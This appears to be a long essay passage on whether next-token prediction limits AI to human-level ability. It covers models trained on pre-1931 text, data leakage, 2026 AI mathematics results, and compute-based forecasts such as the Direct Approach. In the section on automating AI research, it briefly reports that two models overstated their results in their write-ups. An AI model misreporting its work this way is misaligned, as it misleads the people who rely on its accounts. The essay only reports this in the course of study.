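Several teams have trained models on historical text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained the largest, Talkie-1930, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, mostly books from Harvard's library (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is smaller and has an earlier cutoff.

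Luo and colleagues gave all three the same tests. The science questions in the table are multiple-choice questions for schoolchildren, and guessing would score about 25%. The last two columns measure recall, as the share of historical events for which a model could add something correct to a short description, even if it got the year wrong. The science scores are for base models, and the recall scores are for versions trained to follow instructions.

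| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Science questions | Recall of events before cutoff | Recall of events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Both models are weak by current standards. GPT-2 XL, a 1.55-billion-parameter model from 2019, gets 50.8% of the science questions right, and Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, gets 77.4%.

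Part of the weakness comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a model that had the same design and training compute but was trained on the modern web. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models scored similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

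Poor text quality probably explains much of the rest. All of the text comes from scans of printed pages, and the software that reads the scans makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from text transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

The most suggestive result so far is in programming. Levine and colleagues showed their models a few examples of Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new programs. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small share of the problems at least once, and the share grew slowly with training compute. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoding function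 by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Nobody had written about Python by 1930, so the solution goes beyond the training text, although the idea of undoing a shift does not.

#### Leaks from the future

A discovery test is worthless if the training data contains the answer. To check for this, researchers measure the model's loss on descriptions of events from different decades and ask it about events after its cutoff. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the historical models' loss began to rise around their cutoff dates, while a modern model's loss stayed flat.

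The models still picked up some later knowledge. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The current version has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM gave correct answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals and other series that libraries had cataloged under the year of the first volume, so volumes published decades later passed the filter.

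This error matters more for the relativity test than one would guess from the low percentages in the table. It lets in text from long-running journals, where physicists publish, and a few leaked pages could reveal a theory. The recall test also detects fewer leaks in weaker models. GPT-1900 could produce a correct statement about only 13.5% of the events its training data was supposed to cover, so its low score on later events is only modest evidence that the training set is free of leaks.

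Modern influences can also leak in after the first stage of training. To train Talkie to converse, Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern model, to judge its replies and hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version wrote in the list style of modern web articles. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only example answers whose words came from a historical source passage, apart from common function words.

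#### Asking for later physics

Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether their models can arrive at inventions from after 1930, such as the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's theory of computing machines, but they report no results. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla used reinforcement learning to train GPT-1900 to reason about observations that contradicted the physics of its time, including the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

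The score is weak evidence of an ability to make discoveries. The task is to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails on a given observation, which is easier than inventing the theory that replaced it. The observations were also chosen by someone who knew which ones had overturned physics. In 1900 nobody knew that, and those observations were scattered among hundreds of other unsolved puzzles.

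Despite the model's name, some of its training data is also from after 1900. The card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* says that the foundation for the physics models had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. By then Max Planck had introduced the quantum, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactive decay, and Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that Einstein would reinterpret. Another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes a version with a stricter cutoff and notes that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900.

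Some researchers doubt that any model trained on text could pass such a test. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that scientists can patch a theory to absorb small discrepancies, and that a real leap begins only when the old rules become too hard to keep. Its example is Planck's quantum, which had no place in classical mechanics. It also discusses Zahavy's argument, in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026), that Einstein reached general relativity by imagining what it would feel like to fall with an elevator. Zahavy argues that Einstein did not get there by compressing data, because Newton's theory faced no decisive crisis at the time. In Zahavy's view, a language model lacks the bodily experience that Einstein drew on.

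Zahavy is probably right about the data. The main known conflict with Newton's gravity was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, and explaining it would hardly lower a model's loss on a library of old books. But this is about finding a theory during training, and a trained model might still reason its way to one from ideas it learned for other purposes. The books also contain many descriptions of falling by people with bodies, and the relativity test could settle whether those descriptions are enough.

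For now, we would learn very little if a model trained on historical text failed to discover general relativity. GPT-2 XL, which performs at about Talkie's level on standard tests, would not have discovered it with any cutoff. Levine and colleagues expect to collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, which they estimate is enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far weaker than current ones.

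*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes, alongside Hassabis's test, that scientists hide laws of their own in an artificial world and see whether a system finds them, which avoids leaks altogether. It adds that if systems pass both kinds of test but still make no comparable advances in real physics, the remaining laws may be too complicated or too hard to test, for people as well as for AI.

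### Famous discoveries in disguise

Researchers can try to keep a model from recognizing the question instead of removing later knowledge from the model. An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations of the same observations and asked it to identify the reinterpretation, meaning the theory that makes the same predictions with fewer assumptions. Einstein's relativity, for example, does without the ether that Lorentz's theory assumed. The researchers used three episodes from history and two they had made up. They kept the real names in one condition, replaced every name and term with a neutral label in another, and in a third also removed the statistics on how well each theory fit the data.

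| Episode | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or the ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or gray dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing gives 50%, so without the names the model did about as well as chance. Relativity was the exception, apparently because the model could still recognize the formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that the model behaves on these episodes as though it is recalling the answer instead of judging.

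The invented episodes complicate this conclusion. The model could not have read how they turned out, yet its accuracy fell at least as sharply on them as on the real ones. Readers use names both to identify an episode and to understand what kind of thing each quantity is, so a physicist might also do badly if "dust" and "brightness" became arbitrary labels. The researchers could have separated these two effects by giving physicists the same disguised questions. Without that comparison, the test has no bearing on Cunningham's grades, though it is a good reason to distrust any "rediscovery" by a model that has read the history. The model was also small for 2026, and the 60 trials in each condition were repeats of only five questions.

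### Facts seen only once

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) try to use a model's training data to predict how much the model can discover. They start from an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen 1,000 birds, and 100 of them belonged to species that appeared only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates how much of the truth is missing from it.

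In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed that a well-calibrated model must make things up. Such a model gives about as much probability to unseen statements as the true distribution does, and if all unseen statements look equally plausible, nearly all the unseen statements it produces will be false. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption of equal plausibility. They add a frontier of candidate statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given that data.

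Let $\hat\mu$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents $N$. Let $c$ be the model's calibration error, and $\rho$ the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. The expected probability $P$ that the model produces a true statement from the frontier then satisfies

$$\alpha(1-\rho)\,(\hat\mu-c-\varepsilon_1)\ \le\ P\ \le\ \beta\,(\hat\mu+c+\varepsilon_2).$$

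The two corrections are

$$\varepsilon_1=\frac{3e^{-m}}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{N}},\qquad \varepsilon_2=\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Each bound holds with probability $1-\delta$, and $m$ measures how heavily false statements outnumber true ones. Both corrections are small when the training set is large and almost any random statement in the field is false.

Suppose 30% of the facts appear once, the calibration error is 0.05, frontier candidates have a 0.2 to 0.5 probability of being true, and 40% of the model's new statements fall outside the frontier. Ignoring the corrections, discoveries make up between $0.2\times0.6\times0.25=3\%$ and $0.5\times0.35=17.5\%$ of what the model produces. On the frontier, the model makes between one and four false statements for each discovery. No training method can improve that ratio, because it depends only on how far the data determine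 which candidates are true.

The proof assumes that each document contains one statement and that the training data contain no false ones, which is far from true of the internet. It also assumes that the model never groups frontier candidates with facts it has seen when it assigns probabilities. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are hard to estimate, in practice the theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. A model trained on data with more one-off facts should discover more.

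Uzunoglu and colleagues further trained two open models, with 12 and 20 billion parameters, on known materials. Given a material's elements, some of its properties and a description of its crystal structure that omitted the composition, the models had to give the exact formula. The test materials first appeared in a public database after the models' original training data ended. The researchers built training sets of 10,000 examples and varied the share of chemical systems (combinations of elements) that appeared only once, from 0% to 100%. The higher this share, the more new materials the models found. The same happened when the models had to find the single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

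When the models trained on the same examples three or five times, the trend disappeared, as the theory predicts, because repetition made their probabilities less accurate. Uzunoglu and colleagues also tried to rule out variety as the cause of the trend by fixing the number of chemical systems at 5,000. This control is weaker than it looks, because increasing the share of examples from systems that appeared only once also concentrated the rest of the data in fewer systems. When that share was zero, every system contributed two examples. When it was 40%, the remaining 6,000 examples came from 1,000 systems, six from each.

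The experiment compares training sets and includes no people, so it gives no basis for assigning a model any of the four grades. It also varies further training on one narrow task, and the effect of one-off facts in the original training text is still unknown. But it counts against a simple form of the imitation ceiling, because the models gave correct formulas that were in none of their sources. They did this best when the training data contained many different things, each appearing once.

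The theory has little bearing on discoveries that require only reasoning. Under its definition, a statement is obvious if the training data already determine that it is true. Every provable theorem is therefore obvious, since it follows from axioms in any textbook. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention in a footnote that, while they were working on the paper, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 80 years.

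### Mathematics in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that three of the manuscripts contained a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

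*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a count from early December by a writer using the name djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Counterexamples, which a computer can search for and check, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

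These results refute the claim that a system built on human text cannot go beyond its sources. The proofs were not in the training data, because nobody had found them yet.

On each problem it solved, the model did better than everyone who had worked on that problem, as the super-strong grade requires. But the problems were all previously unsolved, so a model that failed on one would do no worse than the mathematicians. To earn the grade for mathematics in general, the model would also have to solve every problem that some mathematician has solved.

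In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew about the human method. That prior knowledge makes the comparison with the human researchers unfair.

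One likely reason for the contrast is that a proof can be checked line by line, while an idea for a training method has to be tested in slow and noisy experiments. Silver and Sutton would expect a model trained on text to struggle with work that depends on experiments. But these models could experiment, so a lack of access to the world can't be the whole explanation. The test also covers only one task, and models released a few months later may do much better.

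### Which stage of training deserves the credit

None of the mathematical results isolates the effect of next-token prediction, because the systems first learned to predict text, then were trained on rewards, and then used a great deal of computation on each problem. There may be no way to divide the success among these three factors. Suppose a system solves 300 problems but would solve none without all three. Measuring each factor by the number of solutions lost when it is removed would give each one 100% of the credit, for a total of 300%.

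A more useful question is whether the base model could have found the proofs by itself. This needs a limit on the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts, and reward training raises this to once in 100. The base model then needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of finding a proof, and the trained model needs 69. If a program can check the proofs, either model could be used. Without such a program, a user would have to find one good proof among thousands of bad ones from the base model, which would make it useless.

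Whether a model can produce a proof is a trivial question if attempts are unlimited, because a program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,278 will eventually write any proof of 1,000 tokens. Its chance of success is about 1 in $10^{5001}$ per attempt, and nobody would say that it knows the proof. A base model deserves credit to the extent that it makes the proof far more likely than random picking does, and likely enough for a search with a practical amount of compute to find it.

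The historical models show how knowledge from pretraining can be wrongly attributed to instruction tuning. Before any instruction tuning, TypewriterLM could say something correct about 6.1% of the events from before its cutoff. After training on only 1,030 example conversations, it could do so for 20.5%. So few examples can hardly have taught it two centuries of history. It had learned about these events by predicting old books, and the tuning taught it to answer questions. Questioning only the base model would have missed more than two-thirds of this knowledge. Talkie's recall rose even more, from 8.8% to 53.3%, though some of that gain could have come from its conversations with Claude.

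Reward training may also create new ability. To measure how much, researchers could give a base model the same open problems, proof checker and amount of computation as a reward-trained version. The base model's training text would have to predate 2026, because later text contains the AI proofs. If the base model solved a famous problem, that would be strong evidence that prediction alone can supply what a proof needs.

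## What compute-based forecasts assume about the ceiling

Some forecasters predict when AI will reach a given level of capability by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a model and when a developer could afford it. They usually forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. They count computation in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Training Chinchilla took about $6\times10^{23}$ operations.

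Every compute-based forecast needs a rule for converting compute into ability, and that rule may contain an unstated assumption about whether next-token prediction caps ability at the human level.

### Treating the entropy of English as human level

In an early attempt, *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), Matthew Barnett collected the best published losses on several standard bodies of text, fitted a straight line to each set over time, and noted when the lines would reach 0.6 bits per character, Shannon's lower estimate of the entropy of English. The median date was June 2022 and the average was December 2024, though one line would not get there until 2034. Barnett expected a human-level language model in the mid-2020s, and in support cited a human perplexity of 12, a figure that Shlegeris and colleagues later traced to a rough guess.

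The entropy of text is an odd benchmark for human ability, because people predict text far worse than a model whose loss equals that entropy. Such a model's predictions would match the true distribution of text exactly, and Barnett acknowledged that it would technically be superhuman.

In 2023 Barnett withdrew the assumption that human-level ability corresponds to a loss of $E$. Under the scaling law, the loss reaches $E$ only when the model and its training data are both infinitely large, so no finite computer could reach human level under that assumption. The straight trend lines had hidden this problem, because a falling straight line eventually crosses any level. Barnett concluded that human-level ability must correspond to a loss slightly above $E$, and that a forecaster has to work out how far above.

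The 2021 dates were also too early by their own criterion. The best model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured in 2026 still scored 0.638 bits per byte, though it was given only 512 bytes of context.

### How long a model can pass for human

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a replacement that became known as the Direct Approach. It assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert with plenty of time and good tools cannot tell a model's chess moves from a grandmaster's, the model must play at least as well as a grandmaster, because the expert could use any weakness to tell them apart.

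Compute-based forecasts use k-performance to measure how closely a model imitates a human expert. It is the number of tokens a judge needs, on average, to tell the model's output reliably from the expert's. In chess, moves can take the place of tokens. A model with a k-performance of 250 moves would be very hard to tell from a human expert in a single game, since almost all games are shorter than that.

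Barnett and Besiroglu connect k-performance to loss using a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945. A judge reads one token at a time and tracks the odds that a person wrote the text. An ideal judge knows both the true probabilities and the model's, so each token of human text raises the judge's log odds by the reducible loss $\delta$ on average.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, which means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are then $\ln 9\approx2.20$ or $-2.20$. A judge who is right 90% of the time ends on the correct side in nine tests out of ten, so the final log-odds average

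$$0.9\ln 9-0.1\ln 9\approx1.76.$$

This average equals the average number of tokens read times the average gain per token. Dividing by the gain gives

$$k\approx\frac{1.76}{\delta}.$$

With the rounded constants published in 2022, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats (0.23 with the unrounded constants), of which 0.083 comes from its limited size and 0.163 from its limited data. An ideal judge would therefore need only about 7 tokens.

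Human judges are slower. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that each piece of evidence moves a person's log-odds only $1/s$ as far as it should, where $s$ is the slowdown factor. A judge who noticed only a fraction $1/s$ of the evidence would take equally long on average. The formula becomes

$$k\approx\frac{1.76\,s}{\delta}.$$

With a slowdown of 50, a person would need about 350 tokens to catch Chinchilla.

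Using the loss to estimate k-performance is an approximation, because the loss measures how fast a judge gathers evidence from human text, while k-performance depends on how fast the judge gathers it from text the model wrote. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains that the two rates are about equal only if the model is already close to human.

### From tokens to operations

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. Dividing a compute budget $C$ between size and data so as to minimize the loss gives, in Liu's version of the calculation,

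$$\delta\approx\frac{1070}{C^{0.154}}.$$

A hundred times more compute doubles the length of text over which the model can pass for human. Increasing that length tenfold takes about three million times more compute.

Suppose a model must pass as human for 10,000 tokens with a judge whose slowdown is 50. Its reducible loss has to fall to $1.76\times50/10{,}000=0.0088$ nats, about one twenty-eighth of Chinchilla's. Under the 2022 constants, that takes a model with $5\times10^{14}$ parameters, $4\times10^{17}$ tokens of text, and about $1.3\times10^{33}$ training operations. Under the corrected constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, training takes $6\times10^{30}$ operations. The table repeats the calculation for other slowdowns.

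| Slowdown | Tokens an ideal judge would need | Operations, 2022 constants | Operations, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $1.5\times10^{44}$ | $2\times10^{40}$ |
| 10 | 1,000 | $5\times10^{37}$ | $5\times10^{34}$ |
| 50 | 200 | $1.3\times10^{33}$ | $6\times10^{30}$ |
| 250 | 40 | $4\times10^{28}$ | $7\times10^{26}$ |

Nobody had measured the slowdown, so Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses by members of their research group, Epoch. The averaged guesses gave a 70% chance that the slowdown was between 9.85 and 289, and a 70% chance that the k-performance needed for transformative AI was between 3,129 and 141,714 tokens. If the two quantities are independent, the median requirement under the 2022 constants is about $10^{35}$ operations, with a 70% chance that the requirement is between $10^{28}$ and $10^{42}$. Barnett and Besiroglu criticize an older forecast for spreading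 its estimate over more than 20 orders of magnitude, but a 90% range from the Epoch guesses covers about 23.

Barnett's personal estimate was narrower, at $10^{30}$ to $10^{35}$ operations with 2022 algorithms, and he considered $10^{40}$ a reasonable hard upper bound. The length of text that Chinchilla could write coherently gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. If it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post, the slowdown is between about 10 and 50. For 10,000 tokens, the $10^{40}$ bound holds under the 2022 constants only if the slowdown is at least 4.4.

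Liu estimated the slowdown from a game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies a slowdown of 5 to 14 if the bots had the reducible loss that the scaling law gives for GPT-4. This is weak evidence because the game used several different models, at least some of which had training beyond next-token prediction, and the players were not the trained experts that the Direct Approach assumes.

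Epoch AI estimated dates by combining the compute requirement with trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms. Its published results give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* started from a version of the model with a median of 2033 and changed the inputs. Making the judges only two to five times slower than ideal moved the median to 2076, and a tenfold increase in the required k-performance moved it to 2057. In a related version, the corrected scaling constants cut the median requirement from $10^{36}$ to $10^{34}$ operations and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

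### What the forecast needs from each view

The Direct Approach estimates the compute a model would need to imitate people, but Barnett and Besiroglu do not think a model has to imitate people to be capable. They point out that a model can play Go very well without playing like a human. Their figure is therefore an upper bound, meaning that this much compute would be enough but less might be too. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describes the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, since it also depends on the scaling law continuing to hold.

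If prediction has no human ceiling, a model can become useful long before it reaches the bound. The loss counts every token equally, so much of the model's remaining divergence may come from its style, typing errors or choice of names. A judge can use these to identify the model, but they wouldn't stop it from doing research. A judge might also identify a model because its output is too good to be human.

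The method can't calculate how much earlier the ability would arrive. Epoch AI made a rough adjustment by moving every requirement toward $10^{25}$ operations, keeping five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, so a requirement of $10^{39}$ becomes $10^{35}$. In this adjustment, most of the disagreement about the ceiling is about the size of this fraction. Someone who thinks that models gain abilities only by matching people more closely would choose a fraction near one, while someone who expects superhuman prediction to bring superhuman understanding might choose a much smaller one.

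If there is an imitation ceiling, the forecast extends only to human level. A model that matched good scientists could still transform the economy, because developers could run a great many copies of it. The forecast depends on human-level research being transformative, and it is compatible with either view about whether next-token prediction could take models further.

Liu drew the stronger conclusion from the same mathematics that the first artificial general intelligence will not be a scaled-up GPT. The calculation is that passing for human over a 4,000-word paper would take about two billion times GPT-4's compute, at a cost of some 200 years of global economic output. But Liu's conclusion treats near-perfect imitation as necessary for general intelligence, when it is only sufficient. The calculation shows that nobody will soon pay for such imitation, but a model that is easy to identify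 as a machine might still write papers that pass peer review.

### Where the upper bound could fail

An upper bound is useful only if reaching it guarantees the ability. The guarantee is strongest when even an ideal judge never catches the model. If the judge is slow and must be 90% confident, a model can pass while being much worse than a person.

Suppose human scientists make a fatal mistake once per 100,000 tokens and a model makes one once per 10,000, but the two are otherwise identical. A 10,000-token paper then has a 10% chance of containing a fatal mistake if a person wrote it and a 63% chance if the model did. Yet the divergence between them is only 0.00007 nats per token, so by the formula an ideal judge needs about 26,000 tokens to tell them apart with 90% confidence, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 1.3 million. The model would far exceed any k-performance target based on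 a single paper, even though most of its papers would contain a fatal mistake.

Sempere also questioned the slowdown itself. Judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for it and update faster. People also sometimes misread evidence for one side as evidence for the other, which a constant slowdown doesn't account for.

#### The entropy of text

The calculation takes $E$ as the entropy of text, and because the target is only 0.0088 nats, even a small error in that value matters. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate $E$ with a standard error of 0.03 nats, more than three times the target.

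Suppose the true entropy is 0.01 nats below the level that models of this kind approach, perhaps because they never learn to factor large numbers or because their context is too limited. A divergence of 0.01 nats would then remain however large the model became. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would detect it after about 8,800 tokens, so no amount of compute would get a model to 10,000. Barnett has accepted that a limited context could keep models from reaching the entropy of English, but he sees no fundamental problem if the range of models is wide enough.

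Other estimates of the entropy don't settle the matter. Liu converts the original $E$ to about 0.54 bits per character, while most other estimates are around 0.8. But nearly all of those are upper bounds, so the true value could be well below them.

The law also has to hold far outside the range of the experiments. The 10,000-token target needs about two billion times Chinchilla's compute under the 2022 constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice on dividing compute between model size and data is robust. However, that advice can be good even if the estimate of $E$ is inaccurate. *Skaling* (2026) tests a revised law that usually extrapolates better. On one full set of training runs, its error for larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla form's (0.47 against 1.48), but far from the fitted data it was only slightly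 smaller (2.32 against 2.46).

#### Uneven data

The scaling law describes the average loss over a broad collection of text, of which scientific papers are a small part. If they make up 2% of it, a model could reach the target average of 0.0088 nats with a divergence of 0.2 nats on scientific papers and 0.0049 on everything else. The judge with a slowdown of 50 would then catch the model after about 440 tokens of a paper, rather than the 10,000 calculated from the average.

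This could easily happen if developers have already used most of the good scientific writing. Adding other text would keep lowering the average loss without teaching the model much more science. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the law applies only to the models and data used to fit it, and Epoch AI notes that the data came from the internet, not from scientific writing.

The supply of text is also limited. The 2022 constants imply a need for $4\times10^{17}$ tokens, about 50 million for every person alive. The corrected constants reduce this to roughly 440,000 per person, but the total is still thousands of times what Chinchilla was trained on. Developers could repeat old text or generate new text with models, but the law does not cover repetition, and a model trained on generated text would no longer be imitating only people.

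#### Papers and research

Epoch AI based its threshold on the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, reasoning that AI able to produce work indistinguishable from real scientific work would probably be transformative. Barnett has defended this simplification by arguing that a system must be able to propose hypotheses, design experiments and collect data to produce good papers.

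The argument works for mathematics, where a reader can check the proof, but fails for experiments. Suppose that, given everything known in advance, a drug has a 50% chance of working. A model that reports success in half its papers and failure in the other half matches the human record perfectly, and no judge could tell its papers from real ones by reading them, even though the model has not tested the drug. A judge could find out which papers were false by repeating the trial, but the loss only compares probabilities of text.

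Finished papers also leave out most of the failed attempts behind them, so a model could learn what a successful argument looks like without learning how scientists abandon a bad one. Sempere also wondered whether texts that contain new discoveries fit the mathematical model of language, since it assumes that a long enough sample of text shows how all text behaves. Barnett answered a similar criticism by saying that the method is meant to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches. Forecasters may want to know that, but near-zero divergence from existing papers does not guarantee that a model can think this way.

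### Brain-sized models and long tasks

The older forecast that Barnett and Besiroglu criticized is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. It combines six estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI, all based on biology. One uses the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and another uses the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Three others start from a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and differ in how long its training tasks are.

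For these three, the cost is

$$C=F\times H\times n.$$

$F$ is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, and $n$ is the number of training samples. $H$ is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network improved its performance. Suppose $F=10^{16}$ and $n=10^{14}$. Training then takes $10^{30}$ operations with a horizon of one second, $3.6\times10^{33}$ with one hour, and about $3\times10^{37}$ with one year.

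None of these quantities depends on who produced the data. A network that predicts what people wrote takes as much compute to train as one that learns from the results of its own actions, if the two have the same size, horizon and number of samples. The forecast therefore assumes that human-made data doesn't cap capability at the human level, or that developers will find other data if it does. Silver and Sutton could accept the calculation for a system that learns from experience, since brains and evolution learned that way, and still reject it for a model that only predicts text.

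The dispute can also affect the choice of horizon. Next-token prediction gives feedback at every token, which suggests a short horizon and a low estimate of training compute. This choice is reasonable if predicting text teaches a model to carry out long projects. Someone who thinks a model has to attempt such projects and learn from the results would choose a horizon of months or years, and expect training to take millions of times more compute.

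### Forecasts from task scores

Newer forecasts mostly avoid the problem by extrapolating performance on tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fits S-shaped curves to test scores as training compute grows. Its predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points. The trend reached human-level performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, at about $6\times10^{25}$ operations. Under the 2022 constants, the 10,000-token target requires about 20 million times as much compute, though forecasters describe both as human level.

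Curves that forecast scores from compute contain no term for a human ceiling, so a forecaster who extends one beyond the human score assumes that the trend doesn't change there. The scores also depend on whatever training developers use. If training on rewards keeps raising scores after imitation no longer does, the curve may continue smoothly without showing what next-token prediction can achieve alone. More elaborate models add more steps and more guesses. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

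Loss returned as a yardstick in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist argued for it as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI measures the loss of its base models on a fixed set of text from its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

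In 2021, Barnett extrapolated loss to a theoretical human level. Pachocki's thresholds are based on what models have already done, and in the forecast, new abilities keep appearing after models have passed human mathematicians on some problems. The forecast therefore assumes no ceiling in this range, at least for a base model with the usual further training.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's post. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, 0.876, but its score of 137 falls between the two. A forecaster therefore can't infer a model's ability from its loss without knowing how its developers trained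 it after pretraining.

Forecasters also can't count on loss falling at a steady rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast. A forecast extrapolated from data ending in 2025 would have badly underestimated the later decline.

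### Training compute in 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ operations in training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a later clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

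Comparing this with the Direct Approach requires adjusting for better algorithms, because an operation in 2026 achieves more than one did in 2022. Epoch AI uses an estimate from computer vision, where algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 per year (80% range: 1.75 to 6). The table applies these rates over four years and compares the result with the target of 10,000 tokens at a slowdown of 50.

| Yearly improvement | $10^{26}$ operations in 2022 terms | Shortfall, 2022 constants | Shortfall, corrected constants |
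|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 times | $9\times10^{26}$ | 1.4 million times | 6,500 times |
| 2.5 times | $4\times10^{27}$ | 330,000 times | 1,500 times |
| 6 times | $1.3\times10^{29}$ | 11,000 times | 50 times |

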